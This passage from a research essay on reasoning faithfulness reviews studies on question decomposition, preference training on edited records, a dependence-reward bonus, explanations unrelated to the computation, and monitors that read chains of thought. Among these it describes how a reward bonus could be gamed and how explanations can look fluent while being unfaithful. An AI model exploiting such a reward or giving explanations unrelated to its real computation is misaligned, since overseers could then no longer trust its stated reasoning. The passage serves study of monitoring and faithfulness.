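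This remedy requires a rule that determines the output, and no fixed rule can turn "the contract says Thursday, and they have agreed on Friday" into a tactful message to a new colleague. Software could still control part of the message. For example, the writing call could leave a blank for the day, and the software could fill it in from the handoff. The day would then always match the handoff, but in the surrounding text the model could still tell everyone to ignore the contract.

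### Answering parts of a question in separate contexts

Limiting the information given to a later step is an older idea. In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model split questions into smaller ones. For example, to decide whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model needs to work out what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. In *factored decomposition*, the model answers each subquestion in a new call that doesn't include the original question. A final call includes the original question, all the subquestions and their answers.

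They compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context. They tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
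| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The subquestion format alone tripled the effect of a planted mistake, so it seems to strengthen the link from the reasons to the answer. It did not protect the reasons themselves from the user's wrong suggestion, which did more damage than it did with ordinary chain of thought. Only separate contexts reduced that damage, because a call that contains just "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?" does not include the suggestion.

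The planted-mistake figures need careful interpretation because the researchers had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning after they planted the mistake. In some cases, the answer may have stayed the same because the model corrected the mistake in the rewrite.

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points compared with chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, then asked it again in the same form and still got no useful answer. The final call also includes the original question, so the model can still answer it directly and disregard any subquestion answers that don't fit its preference. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may explain some of the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

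For the group-chat assistant, a separate call could receive only the contract and report which day it gives. A manager's confident message about Friday couldn't influence that answer, but it could still influence the call that writes the assistant's message.

### Stronger instructions and preference training

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to follow the record. The standard prompt in the checklist experiments does not mention that anyone might edit the record, so a model could reasonably treat a false entry as a mistake. Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts. In one, they warned the model that an outside intervention may have altered the record and told it to give the record priority over the original input. In the other, they called the record "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

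They also tried *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The prompt contained an edited record. The preferred response, y_w, was the output that the edited record implied, and the rejected response, y_l, was the model's original output. If an edit lowers the silicon answer's checklist from seven points to six, y_w is 6 and y_l is 7. Training reduces

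loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l))])

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a response, π_ref is the probability before training, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model favours 6 over 7 more strongly than it did before training.

The table gives F_Strong for the two models that received both remedies:

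| Model and dataset | Standard prompt | Record has priority | Record is the ultimate truth | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3 8B, RiceChem | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 8B, CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RiceChem | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
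| Llama-3.1 8B, TabFact | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Stronger prompts helped Qwen-3 8B on RiceChem but had no effect or did harm on the other three datasets. Llama-3.1 8B got worse on RiceChem and TabFact and better on AVeriTeC. Some larger models gained far more. On AVeriTeC, the strongest prompt raised Qwen-3 32B's score from 0.50 to 0.76, but the model's accuracy fell from 72% to 58%. It agreed with its own checklists about as often as before, so the prompt may have made the checklists worse. A developer who adds such an instruction should therefore check output quality as well as agreement with the handoff.

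DPO has better results in the table, but most of the rise from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem came from Qwen-3 8B's grades matching its own unedited checklists more often. That agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.86, perhaps because the model had become better at counting the items marked True. In the cases where its first grade matched its checklist, the model followed the edit 83% of the time before training (0.52 / 0.63) and 85% afterwards.

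On AVeriTeC, training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklists from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong fell from 0.31 to 0.29. The gap between the two agreement scores therefore widened from 0.41 to 0.64. Someone who looked only at ordinary runs would probably expect the more accurate and consistent model to respond to a corrected checklist.

The problem is even clearer on TabFact, where Qwen-3 8B answered 79% of the questions correctly after DPO, but its answers matched its own queries only 33% of the time. So in at least 46% of cases, the answer was right but didn't match the query. The training was meant to make the model use the record, but the trained model often answered correctly without it.

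These results were stable over three training runs for Qwen-3 8B. Llama-3.1 8B's improvement on CRUXEval is doubtful because its average of 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.14. The researchers attribute this variation mainly to trouble with the output format.

### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

The preference pairs rewarded one particular response to one particular edit. A more general approach is to reward a model whenever its own reasoning makes a difference. Mendi and Bent tried this on the decision to speak or stay silent, after two kinds of fine-tuning had failed to produce a model that both reasoned and decided well. They scored decisions by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for speaking and silence.

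| Version of Qwen3-8B | Macro-F1 without reasoning | Macro-F1 with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Fine-tuned on decisions alone | 0.620 | 0.367 |
| Fine-tuned on decisions that follow its own reasoning | – | 0.455 |
| Reinforcement learning, correct decisions | – | 0.520 |
| Reinforcement learning, correct decisions plus bonus | – | 0.549 |

Fine-tuning on decisions alone produced the best score, but the resulting model outputs no reasoning to pass to the text-generation step. Turning its reasoning back on made it perform much worse than the original model.

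The other kind of fine-tuning kept the model's reasoning in the training examples but trained only the decision after it. The model still reasoned about 99% of the time, but its decisions got worse. Mendi and Bent used only reasoning that had led to the right decision, because an explanation written to fit a known answer would be a rationalization. The training therefore left out the cases the model had got wrong. When half the training examples called for speaking, compared with 13% in the test, the model learned to speak too readily and its score fell further, to 0.357.

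In the reinforcement-learning runs, the model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward for each attempt:

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The first term is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The value of dep is 1 if shortening the reasoning changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. A wrong decision thus gets 0, while a correct one gets 1.3 if it needed the full reasoning and 1 if it did not.

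However, the filler experiment showed that disrupting the reasoning tends to move this model from silence to speaking, whatever the missing part contains. If silence is correct and the full reasoning leads to it, the model returns to its habit of speaking when the reasoning is shortened, and the attempt earns 1.3. If speaking is correct, the model will usually speak after the shortened reasoning too, and the attempt earns only 1. The bonus would therefore go mostly to correct silences, and the model could earn it by depending on the block of reasoning being complete, without relying more on its content.

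The training method makes this worse. It compares eight attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all eight are correct, only the bonus separates their scores, so the model learns only how to earn the bonus. For example, if three of the eight earn it, the average is 1.1125, which puts those three 0.1875 above the average and the other five 0.1125 below.

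Mendi and Bent then repeated the filler comparison, in which half of the original model's real reasoning had preserved 12.6 percentage points more decisions than filler. The gap was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs without it. All six gaps were smaller than the original model's. The average gap was larger with the bonus, but the runs without it varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The scores of 0.549 and 0.520 in the table are also too close to rank, and another version of the bonus scored 0.500.

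They also tested whether the method had too little to learn from. When all eight attempts earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing, even if all eight are wrong. Larger groups and more varied attempts cut the share of prompts where this happened from about 15 in 16 to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off in the same range. This makes it less likely that the missing signal was the main obstacle, although a test of only 60 items could have missed a small improvement.

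A better bonus might require that the decision stay the same when the model keeps the first half of its reasoning, and change when filler replaces that half. Mendi and Bent recommend controlling for content in this way but haven't yet trained a model on such a reward.

### Correct claims beside an unrelated explanation

Training can also target the model's activations. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes models that insert short, checkable claims into their explanations. During training, an extra component learns to predict a checking program's result from the model's activations at the explanation. This component resembles a probe, but training also updates the model, so the activations come to contain the checker's result.

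This approach scored well on its own measure. In a model that comments on the board game Go, the activations at the commentary predicted with 81% accuracy which of ten ranges the player's chance of winning fell into. For code, the match with the checker reached 98.6%. But the code model's explanations described unrelated algorithms, even though they were fluent and accompanied by correct claims. A comparison of a pretrained model with one trained from scratch suggested that limited ability wasn't the cause.

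In a handoff, the decision field could likewise be correct while the explanation beside it is about the acronym, and checking only the field would not reveal the mismatch.

### Choosing training examples by the refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues used activations to choose training data instead of as a training target. They ranked training examples by the size of the refusal cliff, the drop in the refusal score just before the answer:

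misalignment score = I − I′

I is the refusal score on the plateau during the reasoning, and I′ is the score at the end. A request that scores 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.2 at the end gets a score of 0.7. They then fine-tuned two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 700 highest-scoring examples from a safety dataset of about 40,000.

| Training data | Harmful answers, 8B model | Harmful answers, 7B model |
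|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| Full dataset | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 examples chosen by a judge model | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 700 examples chosen by the drop | 5.0% | 3.0% |

These rates are for direct harmful requests. On a second test with harder, disguised requests, both models gave harmful answers 6% of the time after training on the small set, compared with 1 to 2% after full training. Training on the small set lowered general knowledge scores slightly less than full training did.

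So 1.7% of the data produced most of the effect. It is less clear that the drop is a good way to choose that 1.7%, because the main comparison doesn't include 700 examples picked at random. The two tests also contain only harmful requests, so a general increase in refusals could explain the results, as it could when the attention heads were disabled.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning does

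Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only answers that a program can verify, not the reasoning itself. This training can weaken the link between the reasoning and the answer, since Skywork's OR1 followed edited conclusions much less often than R1-32B, the model it was built from. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined whether the training also changes how much the reasoning reveals.

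The researchers planted hints in questions and had another model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The monitor's score is the share of influenced answers it catches multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The scores often rose during training, mostly in the first 300 of 800 steps, and the size of the gain depended on the training data. Averaged over the study's two small models, the early gain was 0.17 for training on instruction-following tasks and 0.06 for science questions. Adding a final stage of instruction-following tasks raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.542 to 0.639. Better task performance didn't reliably bring a better score. In the smaller model, training on very hard problems or allowing longer responses produced smaller gains.

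Higher scores correlated with less attention from the answer to the reasoning, and with more attention from both the reasoning and the answer to the prompt. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security, because the reasoning (R) and the answer (Y) could each be drawing on the prompt (X) separately. However, attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, and a test based on hints in the prompt favours models that attend to the prompt.

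They checked by editing the ends of thinking drafts, as in their earlier work. For Qwen3-4B, versions with higher monitoring scores tended to follow the edited drafts more closely on most tasks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the relationship varied by task. Reasoning that mentions more of the influences on an answer would be better to pass to the writing step, but the resulting text may still not follow it.

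### Resisting a wrong reason

Under most of these remedies, a change in the output counts as a success, but a model trained to make good decisions may instead reject the reasons it receives. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to compare two possible next actions, one from an expert's successful run and one proposed by the untrained model. The model sees the two actions in random order and reasons about them before choosing. It is rewarded for picking the expert's action, and its reasoning is neither supplied nor graded.

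They tested Qwen3-8B on 400 new pairs of actions from simulated household tasks. In one condition, they inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action as if the model had written it, then had the model choose between the two actions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct after its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after the wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
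| Followed the wrong argument | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The last two rows don't add up to 100%, so some responses must have named neither action. Before training, the model's own reasoning didn't improve its choices, but an inserted argument almost completely determined them. After training, its own reasoning improved its choices by about six points, and it followed the wrong argument much less often.

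This is plainly an improvement for a household agent, but on a test of causal reliance it counts as a fall from 81.75% to 28.25%. Preference training on edited checklists would have pushed the model the other way. Liu and colleagues didn't insert correct arguments, so it isn't clear whether the trained model now responds to the quality of the reasons it receives or relies mainly on its own assessment of the situation. If it relies mainly on its own assessment, a writing step built on it would be harder to steer with any handoff, right or wrong, whereas a model that responds to the quality of reasons would still follow good handoffs.

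Even a model that weighs reasons well can lack the information to decide between a handoff and the chat. Suppose the chat says Thursday and the handoff says "the deadline is Wednesday". The decision step may have misread the contract, or it may have seen a new email from the client that moved the deadline. The writing call receives the same text in both cases, so training can't make it reliably right in both. If the handoff is right in 70% of such conflicts, a model trained to always follow it will be wrong in 30% of them, and one trained to always follow the chat will be wrong in 70%.

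More evidence in the handoff makes it possible to tell the two cases apart. For example, "The client's email this morning moved the deadline to Wednesday" explains why the writing call should depart from the chat. But a decision step can invent an email as easily as it can misread a contract, so the system should attach the email itself.
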